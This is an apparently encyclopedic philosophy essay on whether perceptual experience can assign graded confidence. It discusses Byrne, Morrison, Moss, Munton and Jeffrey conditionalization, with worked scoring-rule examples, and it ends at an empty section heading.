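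Perhaps the content is about how much confidence the perceiver *should* have. It could be a claim, such as that the experience supports 93 per cent confidence, or an instruction, such as "Assign 93 per cent confidence!" Byrne thinks these contents leave out the dog too. Pruss accepts that the creature's probabilities may measure how much credence it should have in each animal if it has no other data, but he points out that the creature need not be self-reflective enough to perceive them that way.

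Morrison also mentions instructions for changing your mind, such as "Double the ratio of your confidence it's Isaac to your confidence it's not Isaac." If you were 25 per cent confident that it was Isaac, doubling the ratio from 1:3 to 2:3 would make you 40 per cent confident. Pruss's creature is different because its visual system gives it a figure of .93, rather than a rule for adjusting its prior confidence.

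### A tree in the fog

The best candidate is probably evidential probability, which is how strongly the available evidence supports something. An experience with this kind of content would still be about the animal, because it would present the animal as likely to be a dog. Siegel calls such contents "worldly" and contrasts them with contents about how likely another content is to be correct.

Byrne argues that human experience does not have contents of this kind. He imagines a man, Elmer, watching a tree shrink on a clear day. Elmer's visual system represents smaller and smaller heights, and if the tree shrinks fast enough, it looks to him as if it is getting smaller. Now suppose the tree stays the same size but fog rolls in, and Elmer's visual system represents the probability that it is a tree as .9, then .8, then .7. If the probability falls fast enough, the tree should look as if it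 is changing, by becoming less likely to be a tree. But when fog thickens around a tree, only the fog seems to change.

One could reply that a fall in evidential probability is not a change in the tree. If two witnesses withdraw their statements, a suspect becomes less likely to be guilty, but only the evidence has changed. Elmer can see that his evidence is getting worse, because he can see the fog hiding the tree. This reply seems reasonable, but it requires his experience to represent the tree as likely *given the evidence he now has*. That is close to the self-reflection that Pruss thought the creature could do without. Byrne's argument also relies on how fog looks to us, and nobody knows how a dog running into a bank of fog would look to the creature.

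Carr's *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction* gives a more general reason not to identify degrees of confidence with outright attitudes to probabilities. In Carr's example, you know that a coin is biased 3 to 1, but not whether it favours heads or tails. You are certain that the chance of heads is either .75 or .25, so you don't believe that it is .5. Yet your confidence that the coin will land heads may well be .5, the average of the two. Carr thinks a similar argument works for evidential probability, since you can also be unsure how strongly your evidence supports something. The creature's visual system could likewise assign .93 to "dog" without representing outright that any probability is .93.

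### Holding the whole scene fixed

If these objections are right, degrees of perceptual confidence probably belong to the attitude. But Byrne also has an argument against graded attitudes. When Elmer looks at the foggy tree, his experience is not in fragments that he has to piece together. Byrne thinks he exes one extremely detailed proposition about the scene, which entails every other proposition that he exes. This is the *total content* of his experience. The argument is roughly this:

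1. Every experience has a total content.
2. If perceiving is a graded attitude, one person could ex a total content to degree .7 and another could ex the same total content to degree .9.
3. There are no such pairs of experiences.
4. So perceiving is not a graded attitude.

Premise 3 is appealing because it seems hard to make Elmer's experience less confident without changing what it represents. If the fog were thicker or the light dimmer, he would see thicker fog or dimmer light, so the total content would be different. Once every detail of the scene as it appears to him is fixed, there seems to be nothing left that a different degree of confidence could change.

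Byrne argues that Elmer's senses would be incoherent if he exed the total content outright but exed weaker propositions, such as that there is a tree, only to a degree. The total content entails that there is a tree. If Elmer took his experience at face value, he would fully believe the total content but have a credence of, say, .5 in something it entails. That would be irrational, because a proposition is always at least as probable as anything that entails it.

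### Same content, same feel, same confidence

Byrne also argues that three claims are inconsistent:

- Perceptual confidence: perceiving is a graded attitude, so people can ex the same content to different degrees.
- Confidentialism: if two experiences feel the same, they assign confidence in the same way.
- Intentionalism: if two experiences have the same content, they feel the same.

Suppose that you ex something (take the perceptual attitude toward it) to degree .7 and I ex the same thing to degree .9. According to intentionalism, our experiences feel the same because they have the same content. According to confidentialism, experiences that feel the same must assign confidence in the same way. But ours assign different degrees of confidence, so the two views can't both be true if the degrees belong to the attitude.

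Morrison, who introduced confidentialism, finds it attractive because he can't imagine an experience that feels exactly like his experience of the distant figure but assigns more confidence to its being Isaac. He allows that experiences that feel the same could be about different people. Someone on a distant planet might become more confident that she is seeing Isaac's double, just as you become more confident that you are seeing Isaac. His arguments do not officially depend on confidentialism, but giving it up would be awkward for him, since his case rests on how things look.

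Many philosophers reject intentionalism, often because of inverted-colour cases, in which someone might ex that a spot is red and brightly lit, just as you do, but it feels to them the way seeing green feels to you. Byrne accepts for the sake of argument that this is possible. But it would show only that the same content can come with different feelings, and a defender of graded attitudes needs the same content to come with different degrees of confidence.

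A less drastic solution is to limit intentionalism to experiences that involve the same attitude. There is already some reason to do this, since seeing a cube and holding one may represent the same shape, but they feel different. If degrees of confidence are part of the attitude, the limited thesis allows experiences of degree .7 and degree .9 to feel different, and the three claims no longer conflict. One could instead put the degrees in the content, so that the two experiences differ in content, but then one would again have to find a suitable proposition.

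The inconsistency is therefore fairly easy to avoid. The total-content argument is the greater threat to graded attitudes, because they would still require that a subject can ex a total content to different degrees.

### A creature with no total content

A purely probabilistic perceiver, which spreads its confidence over many whole scenes, does not raise this problem for graded attitudes. A total content would have to entail everything the creature's experience represents, including both that the animal is a dog and that it is a coyote. The creature takes these to be alternatives, so it does not ex any proposition that entails both. The strongest proposition in which it has full confidence is the disjunction of all the scenes, which does not entail that the animal is a dog. Premise 1 is therefore false of this creature.

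Byrne's charge of incoherence does not apply either. It is irrational to be less confident of a proposition than of something that entails it. "It is a dog" entails "it is a dog, a coyote, a wolf or a deer", but not the reverse, so the creature can coherently have full confidence in the disjunction and .93 confidence in "it is a dog".

Morrison could use the same idea to defend graded perception in humans. Suppose you ex outright that a short person with red hair is approaching, and ex to degree .55 that it is Isaac. A short person with red hair need not be Isaac, so this combination is coherent too. The degree could also vary while the outright content stays the same, because Isaac's sister might have a stronger feeling of recognition when she sees the same figure in the same light. Byrne could answer that recognising Isaac is a matter of belief, or that it changes the outright content.

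This answer is harder to give about the oval. You might ex outright that its elongation is between 1.4 and 1.8, with your confidence concentrated near 1.6, while someone else exes the same range with their confidence spread more evenly. The two experiences would then represent the same things outright but differ in confidence. Byrne would deny that this is possible, but he can't use the total-content argument to show it, because that argument depends on the assumption that experience represents a single, fully detailed scene. The assumption is natural for seeing a tomato and a bar of soap in good light, but Morrison denies it for the oval.

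### Sets of probability spaces

Moss's theory of belief suggests another way to put the probabilities in the content. It replaces propositions with sets of probability spaces. In an interview with 3:16 AM, she gives the example "it's unlikely that Jones smokes". The content of this sentence is the set of all probability spaces that assign a low probability to Jones's smoking.

The content of the belief that P has a probability of .6 is {μ : μ(P) = .6}, the set of probability assignments that give P a probability of .6. *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* contrasts this with keeping the simple content P and attaching a degree of belief to it. Moss combines P and the degree in a single complex content.

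A review of Moss's book *Probabilistic Knowledge* points out that believers need not mentally represent these enormous sets. A Bayesian can describe someone's whole state of opinion as a single probability space. Believing a probabilistic content then just consists in that space being a member of the set.

According to MacFarlane, these contents classify information states rather than possible states of the world. Suppose you have read tonight's weather forecast and your neighbour hasn't. You both live in the same world, but "it is likely to snow" may fit your information and not hers. So its content can't be the set of possible worlds in which it is true.

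Moss's contents suit Pruss's creature well. The content of its experience could be the set of assignments on which μ(dog) = .93, μ(coyote) = .03, μ(wolf) = .03 and μ(deer) = .01. If the creature sees that nothing can be two of these animals at once, we can add that μ(dog and coyote) = 0, and so on for the other pairs; otherwise we can leave this out. If its probabilities are rough, we can replace μ(dog) = .93 with μ(dog) > .9. The creature need not be self-reflective, because none of this content is about its own credences.

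The theory also explains what happens in the fog. As the fog thickens, the content of Elmer's experience changes from one on which a tree is very likely to one on which it is less likely. But his experience never attributes a changing property to the tree, so the theory doesn't imply that the tree should look as if it is changing. The theory also makes the three inconsistent claims consistent, because it gives different contents to experiences with different degrees of confidence. Byrne calls Moss's account highly relevant to his topic, but leaves it aside for lack of space.

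Ordinary seeing can have the same general kind of content as the creature's perception. For Moss, the content of a full belief that a tomato is red is a set of probability spaces that assign probability only to possibilities in which the tomato is red. If perception is similar, you and the creature have the same outright attitude and differ only in its content.

### Neither true nor false

The drawback for the propositional view is that Moss's contents are neither true nor false of the world. One could still call them propositions, but not in the propositional view's sense of the word. The instruction to assign a certain confidence is also neither true nor false. Morrison thinks it is "merely terminological" whether to call an instruction a proposition, but it matters here because the propositional view likens perception to belief, and one cannot believe an instruction. In his later paper,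 Morrison mentions the possibility that an experience represents an ordered pair, such as <.6, that the sign is blue>. Only the proposition in this pair, not the pair itself, is true or false.

| Description of the creature's state | Is the content true or false? | Is the attitude outright? |
|---|---|---|
| Several graded attitudes, one to each proposition | yes | no |
| One relation to several weighted propositions | each proposition is | no |
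| Attitude to a proposition about evidential probability | yes | yes |
| Attitude to an instruction | no | yes |
| Attitude to an ordered pair of a number and a proposition | no | yes |
| Attitude to a set of probability spaces | no | yes |

Only the description in terms of evidential probability is compatible with both parts of the propositional view. The creature might represent its evidence, but nothing in Pruss's example requires it to, so we can stipulate that it doesn't.

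### Attitude and content in the visual system

It is not obvious how having a .93 attitude to "dog" differs from having an outright attitude to a content that gives "dog" a probability of .93. In *Probabilistic Representations in Perception*, Gross asks how we could tell which the visual system has. His question is about unconscious processing, but it also arises for experience.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea holds that an unconscious state represents something if it carries information about that thing which helps to explain how the system does its job. States in the visual system may carry information about probabilities in this way. Gross responds that if they do, Shea has to say that they represent probabilities, which puts the probabilities in the content. Gross also considers the alternative that the probabilities belong to the attitude, and finds reasons on both sides.

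One reason to put the probabilities in the attitude rather than the content is that doing so seems to require less sophistication. A young child can be more or less sure that it is cold before she has the concept of probability. But evolution may have equipped the visual system to represent probabilities, in which case it would not have to learn to do so as the child does.

Another objection to putting probabilities in the content is that if a state represents a probability, there should be some objective probability for it to get right. The visual system may estimate how likely its own noisy neurons are to respond in a certain way to a vertical line, and there could be an objective fact about that. It is harder to find an objective fact about the updated probability that this particular line is vertical. Still, a state can represent something that does not exist. Philosophers who think that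 nothing is really coloured can still accept that we see things as coloured.

One reason to put probabilities in the content is that a single perceptual state might need several of them. Suppose you see a red square and a green circle. Your experience has to link red with the square and green with the circle, which it can do only if its content has some structure. Likewise, if one state represents an object's colour with near certainty and its shape with much less, its content may have to link each probability to the right feature. But Gross knows of no clear case in which a scientific model assigns separate probabilities to different aspects of one state. The creature's four probabilities don't count, because they form a single distribution over what kind of animal it is.

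Shea thinks separating attitude from content is useful when a system can reuse the same representation in different roles. The visual system might do this if one group of neurons always stood for a vertical line and fired more strongly the more probable the line was. But even then, the strength of firing could either represent the probability or be the degree of the attitude. Gross concludes that, for unconscious processing, there may be no fact of the matter about which is right, though he thinks suspending judgement is also reasonable. Morrison reports that Shea is not convinced that the distinction applies to nonconceptual representations, but generally prefers to put probabilities in the content.

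### Speed, direction and velocity

Carr argues for a similar conclusion about belief, from what she calls the measure theory of mental content. On this theory, we use propositions to keep track of people's mental states much as we use numbers for the sizes of pizzas. Crane makes a similar comparison with weights in kilos, but Carr draws a further conclusion from it.

Carr thinks we can accurately describe confidence as part of either the attitude or the content, just as we can describe a bird's flight by giving its speed and direction separately or by giving its velocity, which combines the two. On this view, it is pointless to ask where confidence really belongs. One theorist might describe you as having credence .6 in a proposition that is true in some possible worlds and false in others. Another might describe you as having an outright belief whose content is a set of pairs, each consisting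 of a possible world and a probability function that assigns .6 to the proposition. The two descriptions may attribute the same causes and effects to your state. If so, Carr concludes, there is no psychological difference between them for introspection to discover.

This means only that whether the probability is part of the content or the attitude depends on the system of measurement. It can still be true that you have either state, just as it can be true that a bird is flying at 20 miles per hour even though you could have given its speed in kilometres per hour.

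If this applies to perception too, we can describe Pruss's creature as having either graded attitudes to ordinary propositions or an outright attitude to probabilistic contents. But neither description fits the propositional view, which requires an outright attitude to something true or false. Carr's pairs are true or false only relative to both a world and a probability function. Choosing one function as correct, perhaps the one that matches the creature's evidence, would make them simply true or false, but then the content would again be about evidential probability.

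A defender could use a system of measurement that records only the proposition "it is a dog" and ignores the .93. That would be like recording a bird's direction but not its speed. The record might be accurate, but it would not explain why the creature approaches when the figure is .93 and stays put when it is .59.

Carr does not claim to have proved the measure theory. Anyone who agrees with Crane that content is what an experience consciously conveys has a reason to resist it, because on that view theorists cannot choose whether the animal looks *likely to be a dog* or looks, to a high degree, *to be a dog*. Yet it is hard to say how the animal would look different in the two cases.

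## Accuracy and illusion when perception is graded

The propositional view identifies what an experience represents with what would make it accurate. This is much harder to specify if the experience divides confidence among several possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perceptual content uses "contents" to mean accuracy conditions, so by its definition an experience without them has no content, however much information it gives you about your surroundings.

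### A ball at some distance

Morrison considers a basketball that rolls away from you and stops. For simplicity, he supposes that your experience, which he calls e1, represents only four possible distances. He compares it with another experience, e2, that you might have had from a different angle or in different light.

| Experience | 6 metres | 7 metres | 8 metres | 9 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
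| e1 | .20 | .38 | .42 | 0 |
| e2 | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 |

If accuracy depends only on how much confidence e1 gives to the ball's actual distance, e1 is never completely accurate. It is most accurate when the ball is 8 metres away, but an experience with full confidence in 8 metres would be more accurate still. If confidence in any distance within a metre of the actual one counts equally, e1 is completely accurate when the ball is 7 metres away, because all its confidence is in 6, 7 and 8. Morrison sees no objective way to choose between these standards, and concludes that there is no objective fact about whether e1 has accuracy conditions.

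He thinks there is often no objective ranking of experiences either. Suppose the ball is actually 6 metres away. We might give full credit for confidence in 6 metres and less credit for confidence in distances further off. A steep rule could multiply the four confidences by 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and a gentle rule could multiply them by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The totals, where higher is better, are:

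| Rule | e1 | e2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steep | .342 | .356 |
| Gentle | .530 | .521 |

The steep rule ranks e2 higher because e2 assigns more confidence to exactly 6 metres. The gentle rule ranks e1 higher because its confidence in 7 and 8 metres makes up for its lower confidence in 6. Morrison states these results the other way round, but his argument requires only that the order changes with the rule.

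### Better ways to keep score

The disagreement might arise only because these rules are bad ones. Morrison mentions that formal epistemologists, who face the same problem with degrees of belief, usually look for constraints that any plausible ranking must satisfy. A common constraint is that a scoring rule should be *proper*, which means that your expected score is best when you report your real probabilities.

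Neither of Morrison's rules is proper. Suppose your real probabilities are those of e1, and extend the gentle rule to the other distances in the same way. Your expected score is about .65 if you report those probabilities, but it is .69 if you pretend to be certain that the ball is 7 metres away. A visual system cannot pretend, but it would be odd to measure e1's accuracy by a standard on which a different experience has a higher expected score, given e1's own probabilities.

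The Brier score is proper. For each distance, you take the gap between the confidence assigned and the ideal confidence, which is 1 for the actual distance and 0 for the others. You then square the gaps and add them up. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. To see why the rule rewards honesty, suppose that something has probability p and you report q. Your expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

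which is smallest when q equals p. With the ball at 6 metres, the scores are:

- e1: .80² + .38² + .42² + 0² = .961
- e2: .75² + .25² + .25² + .25² = .750

So e2 is more accurate. But the Brier score ignores how close the wrong distances are to the right one, and closeness seems to matter for a ball. The ranked probability score takes it into account by asking whether the ball is at most 6 metres away, at most 7, and at most 8. With the ball at 6 metres, all three answers are yes, so the ideal confidence in each is 1. To get the confidence that e1 gives each answer, we add up its confidences from the nearest distance outwards, which gives .20, .58 and 1. For e2 the figures are .25, .50 and .75. We then square and add the gaps as before:

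- e1: .80² + .42² + 0² = .816
- e2: .75² + .50² + .25² = .875

Now e1 is more accurate. This rule is also proper, because it applies the same kind of penalty to each yes-or-no question, so using only proper rules does not remove the disagreement.

Even if we agree that closeness matters, what you want to do with the ball still affects which experience counts as more accurate, as Morrison's relativism predicts. If you can reach balls only up to 6 metres away, you might count the question about 6 metres twice. The rule is still proper, but the scores become 1.456 for e1 and 1.438 for e2, so e2 again counts as more accurate.

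The two standard rules also disagree about where the ball would have to be for e1 to be as accurate as possible:

| Actual distance | Brier score of e1 | Ranked probability score of e1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 metres | .961 | .816 |
| 7 metres | .601 | .216 |
| 8 metres | .521 | .376 |
| 9 metres | 1.361 | 1.376 |

By the Brier score, e1 is most accurate when the ball is 8 metres away, but by the ranked probability score it is most accurate at 7 metres.

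However, both rules give a perfect score only to an experience with full confidence in the actual distance. Morrison's suggestion that e1 might be *completely* accurate at 7 metres relies on a standard that is not proper. If we insist on rules like these, there is an objective answer, which is that e1 is never completely accurate. But this is little help to anyone who identifies contents with accuracy conditions. No distance would make e2, or any other experience that divides its confidence, completely accurate either, so all these experiences would have the same content.

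Scoring rules may also help explain why perceptual confidences should obey the laws of probability. Morrison cites the philosopher James M. Joyce, who argues this way about belief. Suppose a tablecloth must be either crimson or scarlet, and your experience gives .7 to each. Its Brier score is .3² + .7² = .58 whichever shade the cloth is. An experience that gave .5 to each would always score .50, so the first experience is less accurate than it could have been. This suggests an answer to Byrne's question of why giving .7 to each shade would be a defect. But it assumes that the degrees can be compared with an ideal of 1 or 0, which is part of what is in dispute. If *Why Perceptual Experiences Cannot Be Probabilistic* is right that attributions of perceptual confidence are undefined, there is no distribution to score.

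### Propositions without accuracy conditions

Morrison compares his relativism to the view that statues are beautiful only relative to a standard. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because people with different standards of beauty may think they disagree. But two people who score e1 differently can disagree only about which score is more useful to them.

This is not a problem for Crane, who holds that accuracy is distinct from truth. Even portraits may have no single ranking by accuracy. One portrait of Anna might get her face right but leave out the scar, while another includes the scar but makes her face too broad, and it is unclear which is more accurate. But for each portrait, there is a way Anna could look that would make it perfectly accurate, and the propositional view needs only that. There is no way things could be that would make e1 perfectly accurate, so graded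 experiences would be better examples for Crane than portraits are.

Some philosophers, such as Dretske and Robert Stalnaker, identify the content of an experience with its accuracy conditions. Morrison argues that they are mistaken if perception is graded, because what an experience represents is supposed to be an objective fact about it, whereas its accuracy conditions would often depend on how we choose to measure accuracy. He suggests that they instead identify content with something more structured, such as the distribution of confidence itself.

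A less drastic response is to assign the degrees to the attitude, as *Visual Confidences and Direct Perceptual Justification* does. On this view, your experience relates you to the proposition that the ball is 8 metres away, with a confidence of .42. The experience as a whole may lack accuracy conditions, but hopes also lack them and still have propositional contents.

On this response, perception can still have propositional content, but one argument for that claim fails. The argument from accuracy starts from the premise that every experience is accurate or inaccurate, which is false if e1 is a possible human experience and is neither. The response also makes perception less like belief, because a belief is true if its content is true, while an experience with .42 confidence in a true proposition is not accurate just because that proposition is true.

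Defenders of outright experience can keep accuracy conditions more easily. If you experience the ball outright as between 6 and 8 metres away, your experience is accurate at 7 metres and inaccurate at 9. Raleigh and Vindrola admit that such ranges have no sharp boundaries, so at some distances it may be indeterminate whether the experience is accurate. This differs from relativism because the indeterminacy would be an objective fact about the experience and would not depend on anyone's choice of scoring rule.

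Laasik considers a Husserlian alternative, on which the contents of experience are "fulfillment conditions" instead of accuracy conditions. When you see a ball, you anticipate how it would look from elsewhere or feel if you picked it up, and later experiences can fulfil or disappoint these anticipations. An experience can then naturally be right by degrees. But if you walk over and find the ball 7 metres from where you started, we can still ask how far this fulfils an experience that gave .38 to that distance and .42 to another.

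### Colours in Eden

Morrison thinks graded experiences also cause trouble for David Chalmers's theory that experiences have two layers of accuracy conditions. In *Perception and the Fall from Eden* (2006), Chalmers observes that when you look at a red apple, its colour seems to be a simple quality spread over its surface. He calls this quality "perfect redness" and argues that nothing actually has it. Scientists find only complicated physical properties in the apple, and the same apple could normally look red to one community and green to another. If both communities saw it correctly, the apple would be both perfectly red and perfectly green. If only one did, there would be no good explanation of why it was that community rather than the other.

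Your experience of the apple would therefore be *perfectly* veridical only in a world like Eden, where things have perfect colours. But it can still be *imperfectly* veridical, which is what people ordinarily mean by "veridical". For this, the apple needs only a property that plays the role of perfect redness, mainly by normally causing experiences like yours. Chalmers derives the ordinary standard from the perfect one. An experience has an "Edenic content", the condition for its being perfectly veridical, and it is imperfectly veridical if the actual world matches this content well enough.

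Morrison objects that some graded experiences might not be perfectly accurate in any world. Suppose your experience of the tablecloth assigns .7 confidence to its being crimson and .3 to its being scarlet. Even in an Eden where the cloth is perfectly crimson, your experience assigns some confidence to its being scarlet. So it has no Edenic content, and there is nothing for the actual world to match.

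Chalmers could say that the experience distributes confidence over several Edenic possibilities, including one with a perfectly crimson cloth and one with a perfectly scarlet cloth. Morrison allows this but replies that "Edenic" would then need a new explanation, because neither colour would match the experience perfectly. That seems acceptable, since each perfect shade could still have an ordinary counterpart in the actual world, and Chalmers would give up only the idea that a single possibility fits the whole experience.

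Chalmers mentions Aaron Zimmerman's suggestion that an experience has a single graded content, which the world can satisfy perfectly or imperfectly. Chalmers thinks this leaves out some useful structure, such as how the two standards are related. It also would not help with the tablecloth, because it grades how well the world satisfies an experience, and the problem there is that no world satisfies the experience perfectly.

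### When is an experience an illusion?

If you experience outright that a ball is 8 metres away but it is 6 metres away, you are under an illusion about its distance. Morrison argues that the distinction between veridical and illusory experience is superficial if perception is graded. He imagines seven experiences of a ball 6 metres away, arranged from most to least accurate, and asks where the illusions begin.

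It would be too strict to count an experience as illusory whenever it gives some confidence to a possibility that isn't actual. Your experience of Isaac would then be an illusion until you were perceptually certain it was him, and colours at the edge of your vision would never look the way they are. It would be too lenient to count an experience as veridical whenever it gives some confidence to what is there. Your experience of Isaac could then be veridical even if it gave more confidence to his being Aaron, and the vaguest experiences would be the most likely to be veridical, because they spread their confidence most widely.

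A threshold between these extremes looks arbitrary. If a veridical experience must give more than .5 confidence to the actual distance, e1 is illusory wherever the ball is. If the threshold is .4, e1 is veridical when the ball is 8 metres away and illusory when it is 7 metres away, although it gives almost the same confidence to both distances. The boundary is also fuzzy, because different measures of accuracy rank experiences differently. If e1 is the least accurate experience that still counts as veridical when the ball is 6 metres away, then e2 is veridical by the Brier score and illusory by the ranked probability score.

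But a distinction without a precise boundary need not be superficial. There is no exact moment at which a child becomes an adult, and the difference still matters. Full confidence that the ball is 9 metres away when it is 6 metres away is a mistake by any reasonable standard. Your experience of the Müller-Lyer lines is also mistaken if, as seems plausible, it gives full confidence to their being unequal. Morrison's argument does threaten the propositional view's explanation of the difference between accurate and illusory experiences. On that view, an experience is illusory because the proposition it represents outright is false, and e1 represents none of the four distances outright.

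Prettyman, in *Perceptual Precision*, argues that perception differs from misperception in precision, not accuracy. On her view, perceptual experience is designed to help us discriminate finely between the properties most useful for action, even if this makes it somewhat inaccurate. That difference could remain even if graded experiences had no accuracy conditions. But it would not replace every judgement about accuracy. If the ball is 9 metres away, something has gone wrong with e1, which rules that distance out, and to say so we have to compare the experience with where the ball is.

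### Trouble for disjunctivists

If graded perception undermines the propositional view, naive realists might hope to benefit. Morrison thinks it is bad news for most of them too, because it conflicts with most versions of disjunctivism, the view that seeing something and hallucinating it are fundamentally different. He gives three reasons:

- Most disjunctivists hold that experience relates you only to objects that are present and to properties they actually have. But if a figure looks as if it could be Isaac or Aaron, your experience relates you to at least one person who may be far away.
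- Most also deny that experience relates you to abstract objects, such as numbers or propositions. Degrees of confidence seem to be abstract objects.
- Most hold that the difference between veridical experience and hallucination is fundamental and sharp. If perception is graded, Morrison says, it is superficial and fuzzy.

The conflict over absent objects is the most serious, because it concerns successful seeing as well as illusions and hallucinations. A disjunctivist who accepted that Isaac can, in experience itself, look to some degree to be Aaron would have to explain this without mentioning Aaron. The argument about abstract objects is weaker, because having a degree of perceptual confidence need not be a relation to a number, any more than having a weight is.

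The argument about hallucination does not seem to undermine disjunctivism, because disjunctivists do not usually distinguish seeing from hallucinating by how accurate the experience is. For a naive realist, you see the ball only if it is a constituent of your experience. It can be a constituent even if you are badly mistaken about how far away it is, and an experience that lacks it can still be perfectly accurate by a fluke. So a naive realist could accept that accuracy is relative to a scoring rule and still maintain that you either see the ball or you don't.

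Morrison adds that he makes no claim about the fundamental nature of experience, and that some disjunctivists already accept relations to propositions. He expects committed disjunctivists to reject his case for perceptual confidence rather than change their view.

### The wolf in disguise

Pruss asks what it would take for his creature's perception to be veridical when its visual system divides its confidence among dog, coyote, wolf and deer. He thinks it is clear that the animal it sees must be one of these four, but he is much less sure what else to require.

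This requirement is easy to meet. If the animal were a deer, the creature's experience would still meet the requirement, despite giving .93 to dog. A visual system could always meet it by giving a little confidence to every kind of animal. So if veridicality required nothing more, highly misleading experiences would be veridical.

Pruss is mainly worried about experiences that are right by luck. He uses "veridical" in a demanding sense, which requires an experience to be correct in the right way. Suppose the animal is a wolf dressed up as a sheep dressed up as a wolf. One of the four alternatives is true, but Pruss concludes that the perception is not veridical, because the animal looks like a wolf due to its outer costume and not because it is one. Suppose instead that the animal is a dog whose groomer has made it look more like a wolf. Pruss says that this perception is perhaps veridical,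 but that he does not know.

The groomed dog is harder to classify. If the creature simply saw a dog, we could ask whether it did so because of the dog's own features. But its experience contains several probabilities, which may have different causes. The shape of the dog's head might raise the probability of dog in the normal way, while the dye in its coat raises the probability of wolf. The experience is then partly accurate for the right reason and partly misleading, and there may be no good answer to whether it is veridical overall.

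Pruss acknowledges that ordinary perception raises similar problems, but he suspects that for probabilistic perception the concept of veridicality may break down, apart from the requirement that one alternative be true. White replies that each of the creature's attitudes is veridical if its content is true, and that whether the attitude's credence is correct is a separate question. This gives clear verdicts, but if the animal is a dog, one of the creature's attitudes is veridical and several are not, so its vision would be mostly non-veridical even when it worked perfectly.

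### Being right on average

Perhaps such experiences cannot be evaluated one at a time. If a weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain and it rains, nobody can tell from that day alone whether she was right. But if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gives that figure, her forecasts are well calibrated. Munton, quoted by Raleigh and Vindrola, uses the same idea in discussing how well-calibrated visual confidences can justify beliefs.

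Suppose you have e1 on a hundred occasions, and the ball turns out to be 6 metres away on 20 of them, 7 metres away on 38 and 8 metres away on 42. Your visual system is then perfectly calibrated for this experience, and we can say so without choosing a scoring rule. Calibration also suggests a distinction between bad luck and illusion. If the ball is at 6 metres this time, your experience gave more weight to the wrong distances, but your vision need not be faulty. If balls that look this way are nearly always at 6 metres, your vision is systematically misleading. The groomer's dye misleads similarly, by giving a dog an appearance that normally belongs to wolves.

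But calibration is not enough to make perception good. Imagine that balls stop equally often at each of the four distances, and that someone has e2 whenever she looks at a ball, wherever it is. She is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who always has full confidence in the correct distance, but only the second person can find the ball. To say how much better the second person's vision is, or to compare two people who fall between these two, we again need a measure of accuracy.

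Morrison gives an example of such a comparison. Esther and Delilah have the same experiences in every situation but one, in which Esther has e1 and Delilah has e2. If the ball is 6 metres away in that situation, Delilah's vision is more reliable on average by the Brier score, and Esther's is more reliable by the ranked probability score. So we still have to choose between the two scores even when we average over many cases.

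Calibration also depends on which cases we include. Your experiences of distance might be well calibrated for basketballs in a gym and badly calibrated for buoys at sea, so there may be no single answer to whether a particular experience comes from a well-calibrated system. Even if there were, calibration would not give the experience the kind of accuracy condition the propositional view requires, because it depends on what happens on other occasions and not just on where this ball is now.

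## How perception supports degrees of belief

Even an experience without accuracy conditions can make you more confident of some things than of others. When you look at a tree through light mist, you may become fairly sure, but not certain, that it is an oak. If your experience represents a proposition outright, as the propositional view says, it is not obvious why you should be only fairly sure, or exactly how sure you should be.

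### Munton's argument

Munton asks "what determines the probability that visual evidence receives?" and thinks that defenders of outright experience have no good answer. As Raleigh and Vindrola quote her, she finds a tension between four claims:

- Vision directly justifies some beliefs about the world, without help from other beliefs.
- It does so because of its content.
- This direct justification comes in degrees.
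- Vision is not a graded attitude to its content.

Suppose Elmer sees the tree clearly if he goes to the window before the fog is thick, and less well if he goes later. Munton thinks that both experiences represent a tree. If both represent it outright, rather than with some degree of confidence, they should justify his belief equally well, but the later experience justifies it less. One could say that Elmer infers a lower credence from a belief about how reliable his eyes are in fog, but then the justification would no longer be direct. In *Visual Confidences and Direct Perceptual Justification*, Munton therefore rejects the claim that experiences represent things outright. On this view, the earlier experience presents the tree with high confidence and entitles Elmer to a high credence, while the later one presents it with moderate confidence and entitles him to a moderate credence.

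This argument assumes that thicker fog does not change the relevant content of Elmer's experience. If it does, the four claims are consistent, because different contents can justify a belief to different degrees.

### Learning by candlelight

To see what Munton's view might add, it helps to look at how credences are supposed to change. According to the standard rule, ordinary conditionalization, if an experience teaches you E and nothing more, your new credence in any proposition A should be your old credence in A given E:

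P_new(A) = P_old(A | E) = P_old(A and E) / P_old(E)

Suppose 40 per cent of the plums in a bowl are dark, and 30 per cent are both dark and ripe. You pick one up and see that it is dark. Your credence that it is ripe should now be .3/.4, or .75. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, gives two conditions for updating this way. You must now fully believe that the plum is dark, and you must not have changed your mind about how its being dark bears on everything else, such as whether it is ripe.

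In poor light, you may not fully believe anything about an object's colour. Jeffrey's best-known example is a tablecloth seen by candlelight. Suppose that a glimpse leaves you with credence .7 that the cloth is green, .25 that it is blue and .05 that it is violet. Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. If E1, ..., En are alternatives of which exactly one is true, and the experience changes your credences in them to x1, ..., xn, then for any A:

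P_new(A) = P_old(A | E1) × x1 + ... + P_old(A | En) × xn

If you own the shop, you may want to know whether the cloth will sell tomorrow. Say the chance of a sale is .4 if it is green, .4 if it is blue and .8 if it is violet. Your new credence in a sale should be

.4 × .7 + .4 × .25 + .8 × .05 = .28 + .10 + .04 = .42

If your credences in the three colours were .3, .3 and .4 before the glimpse, your credence in a sale was .56, so the glimpse lowered it. If daylight later shows you that the cloth is violet, your credence in a sale can rise to .8. Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which one of the alternatives gets a credence of 1.

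Schwarz (2018) points out in *Imaginary Foundations* that Jeffrey's rule follows from the laws of probability, as long as your credence in a sale given each colour stays the same. The rule spreads a change in your opinion about the colour to the rest of your opinions. It does not explain why the glimpse should leave you with .7 for green rather than .5, because Jeffrey describes only the effects of the experience. Rudolf Carnap raised this difficulty in letters to Jeffrey in 1957, and Schwarz reports that nobody has found a plausible solution since.

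Experiences of the same kind shouldn't always change your credences by the same amount. Suppose one glimpse raises your credence that an object is green from .3 to .6, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. You learn almost nothing new if you look again from the same place in the same light. Yet multiplying the odds by 3.5 again would raise your credence to .84, and a few more glances would make you nearly certain. The same problem affects Morrison's suggestion that an experience might instruct you to double a ratio of confidences.

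### Matching your credence to your experience

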